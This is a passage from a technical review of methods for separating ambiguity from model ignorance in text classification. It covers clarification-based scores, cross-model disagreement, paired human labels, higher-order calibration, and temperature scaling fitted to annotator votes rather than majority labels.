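*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem, which is that the model's ignorance can affect the answers used to score ambiguity. Suppose a tweet about "blues" has one clarification that mentions how dealers use the word and another how musicians use it. A model that doesn't know the drug slang might label both unrelated to opioids, and the score would be 0 even though the tweet is ambiguous. Two clarifications with the same meaning can also get different labels because of their wording, which makes a clear text look ambiguous.

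One method skips the answers and scores only the clarifications. A model writes the clarifications and groups those with the same meaning, and the score is the entropy of the groups' relative sizes. If three of five clarifications describe a weary speaker and two a pleased one, the score is 0.97 bits. The model can also estimate how likely each reading is, so that rare readings count for less.

On three benchmarks covering factual questions, questions about images and database queries, the best version detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.63, against 0.61 for methods that use answers. It also needed between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as many output tokens. However, an AUROC of 0.63 is still too low to rely on for individual texts.

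Leaving out the answers is a problem for text classification because different readings of a text often matter only if they lead to different labels. Nahum and colleagues want to count readings that currently lead to the same answer, since the difference could matter later in a conversation. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. In a labelling project, such differences usually don't matter. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" has two readings, but both belong under "animals" if the task is to label the topic.

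Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give a definition that suits a fixed list of labels better. It has three conditions:

- The clarified input has exactly one right answer.
- That answer is also a right answer to the original input.
- Clarifications with the same answer count as one.

"Great, another meeting, said Sam" fails the first condition because its tone is still unclear. The two readings of the bird sentence count as one reading if the task is to label its topic, but as two if the task is to decide which thing can talk.

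Tang and colleagues also distinguish the answers an input allows from the answers a particular model has learned. For "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the later film has just one answer to choose from, although the question is just as ambiguous.

To estimate which answers a model has learned, one method has it list possible answers, write a clarification of the question for each, and answer each clarified question several times. The method keeps an answer if the model repeats it often enough. In tests on factual questions and database queries with four models, including GPT-5.5, this gave the best match to the reference answers in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Most older ambiguity scores, designed to detect ambiguity in the input itself,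 were close to chance at predicting whether a model had learned more than one answer.

A classifier already has a list of possible answers, so the same procedure could start from the codebook. For each label, the model would write a reading of the text that fits the label and then classify that version. But a model can invent a reading to justify almost any label, so people would still have to judge whether the readings are plausible. Tang and colleagues also warn that a model may keep returning to a wrong answer.

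### Changing the model

Comparing different models makes confident mistakes easier to detect. One option is to fine-tune several adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the same large model. Each adapter starts from different random values and learns from the project's labelled texts while the original weights stay fixed. The standard formula then splits the uncertainty in the adapters' predictions into aleatoric and epistemic parts. This requires access to the weights, and the adapters probably share most of the large model's gaps. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026), such ensembles improve calibration but require significant extra computation.

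Hamidieh and colleagues instead compare existing models from different companies and need only their written answers. They measure how similar one model's repeated answers are to each other, and how similar they are to the other models' answers. For classification, two answers can count as similar only if their labels match. If the model gives label $k$ with probability $p_k$, and the comparison models give it with average probability $q_k$, their three scores become

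$$\text{AU} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2, \qquad \text{TU} = 1 - \sum_k p_k q_k, \qquad \text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$$

AU is the chance that two runs of the model disagree, and TU is the chance that the model disagrees with a randomly chosen comparison model. Suppose a model labels a post "positive" every time, while three of four comparison models always label it "negative". AU is 0, so repeated runs would reveal no uncertainty, but EU is 0.75.

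The names AU and EU are again imprecise. AU measures one model's inconsistency, which can come from ignorance as well as ambiguity. EU can be negative. For example, if the model is split 60/40 between two labels and all the others always choose its more likely label, EU is −0.08.

The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks that included factual questions, translation, summaries and mathematics. A larger model judged whether the answers were right. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, the wrong ones had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones, so comparison with other models helped to expose errors that asking one model repeatedly had missed.

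On every task, TU also ranked errors better on average than AU did with the same number of answers per question, ten. Its AUROC was 0.15 higher on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain 20% of answers on that task, the rest were 69.2% accurate with TU and 66.2% accurate with AU. For GPT-4o on a separate set of factual questions, the AUROC was 0.70 with TU and 0.59 with AU.

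Comparing models helped most when a question had one right answer. It was less useful for summaries, where models can disagree and all be right. For classification, this suggests that comparing models will estimate epistemic uncertainty best on clear texts, since models also disagree more on texts that people disagree about.

EU, like the epistemic part of the standard formula, can be 0 when models trained on similar data all make the same mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their score can underestimate epistemic uncertainty in this way. Choosing models from different companies reduces the risk but does not remove it.

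*Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev et al., 2023) combines epistemic and aleatoric scores to decide which texts to send to human moderators. Epistemic scores alone did poorly on toxicity detection, where people often disagree about the label. The combined score identified errors better, both there and on other ambiguous tasks, but it does not show why a text is doubtful.

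### Comparing the methods

Researchers who can see only a model's labels can still compare models or generate clarifications, while the other methods require token probabilities or access to the model's weights. The evidence for finding confident errors is strongest for comparing models, though it comes mostly from tasks other than classification. Generating clarifications addresses ambiguity most directly, but its accuracy is still low. The experiments described here did not check the scores against the votes of many annotators on the same texts, so they don't show how well any of these methods separates the two kinds of uncertainty in text classification.

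| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What it computes | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of demonstrations (Ling and colleagues) | Labelled examples in the prompt | Text and model | Average entropy ("epistemic") and the remainder ("aleatoric") | Token probabilities | Doubt that remains with the examples fixed comes from the model |
| Hypothetical example (Jayasekera and colleagues) | One extra example and its label | Text, model and original demonstrations | Upper bound on aleatoric part, lower bound on epistemic part | Token probabilities | Predictions behave like an average over hidden rules |
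| Self-function vector (Chung and colleagues) | The model's internal state | Text, demonstrations and weights | Entropy after adding the vector, and the remainder | Internal activations and labelled examples | The vector represents the inferred task |
| Clarifying and answering (Hou and colleagues) | Reading of the text | Model | Mutual information between reading and answer | Answers | The model knows the right answer for each reading |
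| Clarifying only (Nahum and colleagues) | Reading of the text | Original text | Entropy over distinct readings | Generated text | The generated readings are plausible and representative |
| Returning to the same answer (Tang and colleagues) | Reading of the text | Model | The set of answers the model returns to | Answers | A model that returns to an answer knows it |
| Fine-tuned adapters | Small sets of extra weights | Text, prompt and original model | The standard split | Weights and labelled texts | The adapters disagree where knowledge is missing |
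| Several models (Hamidieh and colleagues) | Model | Text and prompt | Disagreement within one model, and the extra disagreement with others | Answers | The models are about equally good and make different mistakes |

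## Separating the two with several human labels per text

Comparing models can miss a gap in knowledge that all the models share. Human labels can expose such a gap if at least some texts have more than one label.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts that mention "blues" from each of two communities, and gives "pills" and "music" a probability of 50% each on every post. In the first community, every post is ambiguous, and half of all annotators would choose each label. In the second, every post is clear to anyone who knows the slang, but half are about pills and half about music, and the classifier cannot tell them apart. With one label per post, both communities produce about 500 "pills" and 500 "music" labels, so the classifier looks well calibrated in both. With two labels per post from independently chosen annotators who know the slang, the labels would differ on about half the posts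 in the first community and almost none in the second.

| Two annotators' labels | Every post ambiguous | Every post clear |
|---|---|---|
| Both "pills" | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Both "music" | 25% | 50% |

Most real collections fall between these extremes. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who would choose "pills" for a given post, and $m$ the average of $p$ over all posts with the same prediction. Two annotators both choose "pills" with probability $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$, which exceeds $m^2$ by exactly the variance of $p$. It follows that

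$$\underbrace{2m(1-m)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

This is the same variance split as before, except that the probabilities vary between texts instead of between models. The aleatoric part is the rate at which two annotators disagree, so a project can measure it by counting disagreements. Suppose a classifier predicts "pills" with 70% probability for a group of posts, and 70% of their labels are in fact "pills". The total uncertainty is then 0.42. If two annotators disagree on 30% of those posts, the aleatoric part is 0.30 and the epistemic part is 0.12. With 1,000 posts, the margin of error on the disagreement rate is about three percentage points. The proof that no score computed from one prediction can measure its error does not apply here, because the second label adds information from outside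 the prediction.

### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two annotators' labels for the same input. It predicts one label, then sees that label and predicts the other. They compare this to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the subject. If $P(y)$ is the model's probability for label $y$, and $P(y \mid y)$ its probability for $y$ after seeing that another annotator chose it, the epistemic variance is

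$$V(y) = P(y)\,\bigl[P(y \mid y) - P(y)\bigr]$$

Suppose a model's prediction for a post is 50/50. If the model treats the post as ambiguous, its prediction stays at 50% when it is given "pills", so $V$ is 0. If it treats the post as having one clear label, its prediction rises to 100%, and $V$ is 0.25, the maximum.

These numbers reflect only the model's beliefs unless its predictions of pairs are well calibrated. If they are, Johnson and colleagues prove that $V$ equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true shares of annotators, across the texts that the model does not distinguish. At least 95% of those texts then have a true share within $\sqrt{V/0.05}$ of the prediction. A variance of 0.0005 gives a range of 10 percentage points either way. A variance of 0.01 gives 45 points either way, so the range for a text predicted at 50/50 runs from 5% to 95%. For tasks with two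 labels, researchers can use a separate set of pairs to widen the ranges when the model is poorly calibrated, though the published illustration used a million pairs.

The main test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's predicted variance with its actual squared error, and the two should match.

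| Method | Original images: predicted | Actual | Harder images: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks disagreed no more on the harder images than on the easier ones, although their error nearly tripled. They made similar errors, so their disagreement did not reveal the increase, but pair prediction did. However, training used new pairs drawn from each image's 50 or more labels, so the result does not show that two labels per item are enough in practice. The researchers' language test used artificial statements about the digits of π, not text classification.

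### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from two labels per text to any number. Its classifier predicts a mixture of label distributions. For the "blues" posts, it might predict that annotators split 50/50 on every post, or that they split 100/0 on half of the posts and 0/100 on the rest. The classifier is higher-order calibrated if, among all the texts that receive the same mixture, the annotator distributions occur in the predicted proportions.

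When this condition holds, the aleatoric part of the standard entropy formula equals the true average entropy of the annotator distributions for those texts, and the epistemic part equals the average divergence of those distributions from the mean distribution. The proof makes no assumptions about the texts or the kind of model.

However, the guarantee holds only on average. If a classifier gives the same prediction for ambiguous posts and for clear posts with slang it has not learned, the reported split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is correct on average across these posts but wrong for each one. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this inevitable because the classifier does not distinguish those texts.

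Two labels per text are enough for the variance split, which depends only on the averages of $p$ and $p^2$, but entropy requires more. Suppose annotators split 25/75 on half the texts in one group and 75/25 on the other half. In a second group, they split evenly on three quarters of the texts and all agree on the rest, with each label applying to half of those. Two annotators disagree on 37.5% of texts in both groups, but the average entropy is 0.81 bits in the first and 0.75 in the second.

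Recovering the whole mixture takes even more labels. With $k$ labels per text and two possible answers, chance variation in the votes can add as much as $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ to the error, which is 35 percentage points for two labels, 10 for 25 and 5 for 100. Dai and colleagues confirmed the problem on their simulated memos, where they knew the true probabilities. With few labels per memo, predictions could closely match the distribution of observed votes but be much further from the distribution of true probabilities.

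The method works on an existing classifier without retraining, even a language model available only through a company's interface. A project groups texts by the classifier's prediction, collects $k$ labels for each text in a sample from each group, and uses the observed vote shares as that group's mixture. On CIFAR-10H, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving as $k$ rose above two. The images with the largest epistemic share were mostly unusual views or close crops that people recognised easily, while those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or otherwise unclear. The method suits short label lists best, because five annotators can produce only six different tallies with two labels but 201,376 with 28 emotions.

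Pairs of labels for the same text can also correct a system's existing epistemic score, such as the variance among several fine-tuned adapters. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) adds a little random noise to the system's scores, then fits curves that predict how often one annotator says yes and how often two annotators both do. In a simulation with 20 poorly trained networks, correction with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation between reported and true epistemic variance from 0.10 to 0.74. Halving the error of such an estimate takes roughly four times as many pairs.

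They also tried to predict which items two new workers would disagree on, using 300 items from a crowdsourced weather-sentiment dataset with 20 votes each. The top 5% of items by corrected score had 46 disagreements per 100, compared with 31 for a correction that used single labels and 50 for perfect knowledge. The votes were real, but the researchers constructed the scores so that only a method using pairs of labels could succeed. The test therefore does not show that a real classifier's scores contain the necessary information.

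*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proves that calibrated epistemic uncertainty is a stricter requirement than ordinary calibration. In the paper's experiments, methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they met the stricter requirement.

### Adding votes to a model's prediction

To estimate the two kinds of uncertainty for an individual text, Lail combines a language model's prediction with whatever labels that text already has. The model predicts the annotator distribution, $\hat q$. Its prediction then counts as a number of imaginary votes, $\lambda$, called the trust. If $c_k$ real annotators chose label $k$, the combined count is

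$$\alpha_k = \lambda \hat q_k + c_k$$

These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about unknown proportions. Suppose the model predicts 60% entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction, and the trust is 5. The prediction then counts as 3, 1.5 and 0.5 votes. If one annotator chooses entailment and three choose neutral, the counts become 4, 4.5 and 0.5, and the new prediction is 44%, 50% and 6%.

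A regression sets how much to trust the model's prediction for each text, and is fitted to make the labels already collected as probable as possible. Its inputs include the model's stated confidence, the variation in its predictions across prompt wordings, the number of labels, and the text's similarity to labelled texts. If human labels often differ greatly from the model's predictions on some kind of text, trust should be low for texts of that kind.

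The counts also determine how much of the total entropy is aleatoric. With $\alpha_0$ as the sum of the counts, the expected entropy of the annotator distribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\psi(\alpha_0+1) - \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\,\psi(\alpha_k+1)\right]$$

in bits, where $\psi$ is the digamma function. For equal whole-number counts, the bracket reduces to a sum of fractions. With counts of 5 and 5, it is 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10, or 0.646, which gives 0.93 bits. The prediction is 50/50, so the total is 1 bit and the remaining 0.07 bits are epistemic.

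| Counts for two labels | Prediction | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | First label's share after one more vote for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 50/50 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 92% |
| 1 and 1 | 50/50 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 5 and 5 | 50/50 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 55% |
| 500 and 500 | 50/50 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 | 50.05% |

All four rows have the same total entropy, so ranking texts by entropy would treat them alike. But another label would add a lot of information in the top row and almost none in the bottom one.

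### A test with dice

Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice whose true probabilities were known exactly. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how 100 rolls of each die would turn out and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. A quarter of the dice had no description, and the rest had descriptions that gave weak, directional or strong information about their bias. Between 0 and 10 actual rolls of each die served as the labels.

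The two estimates separated well. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.45 with the true entropy of the dice and −0.12 with the prediction error, while the epistemic estimate had correlations of 0.08 with entropy and 0.66 with error. As the number of rolls increased, average epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true 0.892. The separation was somewhat easier because the regression received the type of description as an input, and real texts rarely indicate so clearly what the model knows. Total entropy also predicted error fairly well here, with a correlation of 0.57.

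Stated confidence was a poor guide.

| Information about the die | Average error (0 to 2) | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

When given no information about a die, the model may have confidently treated it as fair. A hint that the die was weighted removed nearly all of the model's confidence without changing its error. The model was also far less confident in its nearly perfect predictions than in its predictions about dice it was given no information about.

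### Choosing which texts to label again

Lail's other test used the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Each item started with between 0 and 10 of its human votes, and each rule chose a tenth of the items to receive more. Lail then compared the updated predictions with held-out votes. The table gives the total reduction in error, measured as Manhattan distance, over the 311 chosen items.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
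|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest expected gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty (entropy of the model's prediction) | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

The epistemic ranking removed 83% more error than total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. Per item, though, it reduced error by only about 0.05, compared with 0.03 for total uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 2. This comparison, which had the best result, was exploratory. Lail had planned to judge the method by the expected gain from one more label, and that rule's advantage over total uncertainty was small enough to be due to chance.

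Choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well and needs no model of uncertainty. This is because the fitted trust was nearly the same for every item, equivalent to about five votes, so the epistemic estimates differed mainly because Lail had deliberately given some items more labels than others. The method might do better on a collection where the model's predictions are much more reliable on some subjects than others, but Lail found no public dataset with such variation and enough labels per text. Both experiments also used only one language model. Until there is better evidence, a project with uneven label counts might as well start with the texts that have the fewest labels.

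### The cost of repeated labels

Each extra label on a text means one fewer for new texts. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured the value of extra votes on three collections of dialogue labelled for emotion. They predicted one annotator's vote on an utterance given zero, one or two votes from other annotators. The first vote reduced the average prediction penalty by 0.84, 0.83 and 0.26 bits in the three collections. The second reduced it by a further 0.32, 0.27 and 0.10 bits, on average a little over a third as much as the first.

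Whether to collect more labels per text or label more texts depends on the purpose. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, when the goal was to rank systems by quality, one rating per document gave more stable results than two ratings per document for half as many documents. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the better choice depended on the metric used to score the models. When that metric was the average distance from human ratings, a reliable comparison of two models on 1,000 items took at least 25 ratings per item.

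With only one label per text, a project cannot separate ambiguity from missing knowledge in texts that the classifier treats alike, however many texts it labels. A second label per text helps to separate them across a group of texts, so only a sample of the group needs one. A project with one label for each of 10,000 posts could buy a second for 1,000 of them, chosen at random within each band of the classifier's confidence, for a tenth of the original cost. Repeated answers from a larger language model would be cheaper still, but they would estimate that model's label distribution, which can differ greatly from people's.

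### When annotators are not independent

The pairs argument holds only if, for a given text, one annotator's label does not affect the other's. Suppose every text in a group divides people evenly, but on 40% of them the second annotator copies the first. The disagreement rate falls from 50% to 30%, so the calculation would attribute 0.20 of the total 0.50 to the classifier's epistemic uncertainty, although the full 0.50 comes from ambiguity.

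Suggestions from a model can have a similar effect because both annotators see the same one. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people to label quotes from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model. People worked no faster with the suggestions but often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Models also scored higher when the researchers used these labels as the ground truth. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators' average agreement with a model's labels rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. Labels meant for measuring uncertainty should therefore come from people who haven't seen the model's answer or each other's.

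Using the same two annotators for every text causes a different problem. If one always marks borderline remarks as offensive and the other never does, they disagree on every borderline remark, even though two random members of an evenly divided pool would disagree on only half. The epistemic part would then be calculated as −0.50, which is impossible for a variance. Assigning annotators to texts at random avoids this but requires a larger pool. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows how much annotators' habits can matter when comparing models. On a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for different groups of raters labeling different batches.

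Random assignment does not help when annotators share a gap in their knowledge. If none of them has heard of Actavis, they may all agree that a tweet mentioning it has nothing to do with opioids, and these methods would count that label as clear.

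## Calibrating confidence when labels are ambiguous

Many projects cannot afford several labels per text but still want well-calibrated confidence scores. The usual fix is to correct the model's probabilities without changing the model, using labelled texts it was not trained on. When texts are ambiguous, the result depends on what the correction treats as the right label.

### Temperature scaling

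The most popular correction divides every label's score by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of label $k$, $p_k$ its original probability and $q_k$ its corrected one. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that the two forms are equivalent, so the correction needs only the label probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. With $T = 2$, the hotel review's 67/24/9 becomes roughly 51/31/19.

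Temperature scaling uses the same arithmetic as sampling temperature, but it fits $T$ to labelled texts, whereas a user chooses the sampling temperature to control randomness. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, pick the $T$ that minimises the average penalty, $-\log$ of the probability given to the recorded label. Suppose a classifier with two labels is 95% confident in every label it chooses but right only 80% of the time. The average penalty is lowest when its confidence is 80%. The two labels' scores differ by $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ and should differ by $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$, so $T$ is 2.94/1.39, or 2.12.

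On a set of news articles with 20 topics, adjusting this one number cut the expected calibration error of a small neural network from 8.0% to 4.1%. On film reviews with two labels, it cut another network's error from 6.6% to 1.8%. A more flexible correction, with a separate weight for every pair of labels, raised the error on the news articles to 9.1%, probably because it had too many numbers to fit.

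Temperature scaling never changes the chosen label, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction of the scores has this property. Keeping the labels fixed is convenient for a project that has already published them, but it also leaves every wrong label uncorrected. With two labels, the ranking of texts by confidence also stays the same, so a reviewer who starts with the least confident labels would check the same texts as before.

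A single temperature also moves the confidence of every prediction in the same direction. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, a model was 95% confident in every label and right on 950 of them, but it was right on only 60 of the 100 posts that contained slang. The best temperature for these posts is exactly 1, which changes nothing, so confidence remains 35 percentage points too high on the slang posts and about four points too low on the rest.

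Another risk with a small calibration set is that the classifier may happen to make no errors on it. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which turns every confidence into 100%. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 20 texts. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard.

### Correcting a preference for certain labels

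A model that favours "hate" whatever the text needs a different correction, one that lowers that label's score relative to the others. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured such preferences by giving GPT-3 an input without content, such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive demonstration, the model rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input and picks the label with the largest result. For a review rated 58% positive, the results are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the label changes to negative.

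Contextual calibration raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and its predecessor by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues point out that its aim differs from that of statistical calibration. The method removes a bias towards one label, but predictions made with 80% confidence may still be right only 60% of the time.

The empty input is not always neutral. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found that in tasks that compare two passages, a model can treat "N/A" and "N/A" as a match and lean towards "entailment". They instead average the model's probabilities for each label over a batch of real, unlabelled texts, and divide by those averages. This can introduce errors when one label really is more common. Suppose 90% of posts are harmless and an unbiased model's probabilities average 90/10. A post it rates 80% harmless would score 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for "harmless" and 0.2/0.1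 = 2 for "hateful", so the correction would change a label that was probably right.

Both methods were developed for older models. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested them on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the version trained to follow instructions. It also tested a new correction, which estimates the averages from 100 labelled questions with equal numbers of each answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

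| Task | Version | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, 3 labels | Base | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| SNLI, 3 labels | Instruction-trained | 53.4% | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| MNLI, 3 labels | Base | 49.2% | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MNLI, 3 labels | Instruction-trained | 59.7% | +4.4 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| Social science exam, 4 options | Base | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
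| Social science exam, 4 options | Instruction-trained | 72.6% | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The instruction-trained version, which is closer to what most projects use, started with weaker preferences and gained less. On the exam questions, there was little preference to remove, and contextual calibration introduced one.

Stronger models still have related preferences. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate 200 film reviews from 1 to 5. Reversing the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive", changed the models' verdicts on 8.5% to 19.5% of the reviews. In further tests centred on the smaller Qwen3-8B, contextual calibration did not reduce this effect. The effect may vary from text to text, in which case one fixed shift cannot remove it.

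Researchers have also extended these corrections to new cases. The probability of a label name with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for length before correcting the preference. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) covers diffusion models, which refine many words of a passage at once instead of writing from left to right. Applying a correction of this type while the model was writing repaired only 4 of 96 test conditions.

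### The trouble with majority labels

As the earlier 51/49 example showed, scoring a model against majority labels penalises it when its confidence matches a divided vote. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration against majority labels is the wrong goal for ambiguous texts. Even a classifier that knew the votes on every text would have to report 100% confidence on every text to get a perfect score.

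They tested the argument on the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. The model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Classifier that knows the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the votes | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The distance between a prediction and the votes is the share of probability that would have to move to another label for the two to match. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the calibration error but left most of this distance. It flattened both very poor and nearly perfect predictions, so there were fewer of each. For comparison, Baan and colleagues used 20 of the 100 votes on each item to predict all 100. Those predictions were far closer to the votes than those of either version of RoBERTa.

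The probability that a label matches the majority's choice differs from the share of people who prefer that label. If 60% of a pool prefers one label, a vote among 100 random members would give that label a majority about 97% of the time, so a model could justifiably be 97% sure of the outcome. Some projects need this number, for instance to predict what a panel will decide. But someone who sees "97%" beside a label will probably assume that the text is clear, so a project should explain which probability it reports.

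### Fitting the temperature to votes

Tao and colleagues show why fitting a temperature to majority labels makes a model too confident about ambiguous texts. Suppose 70% of annotators choose the first of two labels for each text in a group, and the model gives that label a probability of 80%. The table shows the average penalty, in bits, at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Confidence | Penalty against the majority label | Penalty against the votes |
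|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.09 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 1.64 | 70% | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The penalty measured against the majority label keeps falling as the temperature falls, because every recorded label in the group is the same. The penalty measured against the votes is lowest at a temperature of 1.64, where the model's confidence matches the annotators' 70%. Clear texts also influence the temperature, but ambiguous texts always pull it down when it is fitted to majority labels. Tao and colleagues prove that a temperature fitted to majority labels is lower than one fitted to votes whenever the model's confidence in the majority label exceeds that label's share of the votes.

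A second proof shows that the error grows with the entropy of the votes, provided that the model is about equally confident on clear and ambiguous texts and that the majority's share of the votes shrinks as entropy rises. The first condition is a simplification, because models are often somewhat less confident on ambiguous texts.

Tao and colleagues showed the effect without text, using artificial points in three clusters on a plane. Annotators all agree on the labels of the two outer clusters but split 70/30 on the middle one, so every point in it has the same majority label. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels and calibrated it on separate points in three standard ways.

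| | Error against majority labels | Error against the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Platt scaling fits a weight and a constant to the scores, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. Nearly all the remaining error was in the middle cluster. If that cluster holds a third of the points, near-certain predictions where labels split 70/30 would alone produce an error of about 10%. A team with only majority labels would see just the first column and conclude that calibration had worked.

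The remedy is to keep the method and change the target. Tao and colleagues minimise the penalty against the annotators' votes, with $\hat\pi_k(x_i)$ as the share who chose label $k$ for text $x_i$:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k \hat\pi_k(x_i)\,\log q_k(x_i)$$

If each text has only one label, from a randomly chosen annotator, that label can replace the annotators' vote shares, because single votes match the shares on average across many texts. A project that has only majority labels can soften them by subtracting the model's average confidence in the majority label from 100% and spreading the difference evenly over all the labels. With three labels and an average confidence of 80%, each target becomes 87/7/7 instead of 100/0/0.

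Tao and colleagues tested these methods on the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, using half for calibration and half for testing. The models were RoBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-v3-base, both fine-tuned on MNLI. The table gives the expected calibration error against the vote of a random annotator.

| Correction | Target | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.79% | 35.97% |
| Temperature scaling | Majority label | 10.55% | 11.63% |
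| Full linear correction | Majority label | 11.55% | 12.69% |
| Temperature scaling | All votes | 3.22% | 3.45% |
| Temperature scaling | One random vote | 2.82% | 3.20% |
| Full linear correction | All votes | 2.57% | 3.19% |
| Temperature scaling | Softened majority label | 4.16% | 2.65% |

The full linear correction replaces each score with a weighted sum of all the scores plus a constant, so unlike temperature scaling, it can change the predicted label. This flexibility made calibration slightly worse when the target was the majority label. With votes as the target, even the simplest method removed about 70% of the error that ordinary temperature scaling left.

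Ordinary temperature scaling had made calibration worse with the three clusters, but it helped here because both models were so overconfident that their probabilities needed flattening. It still flattened them too little. For DeBERTa, the temperature was 3.81 when fitted to majority labels and 5.28 when fitted to votes.

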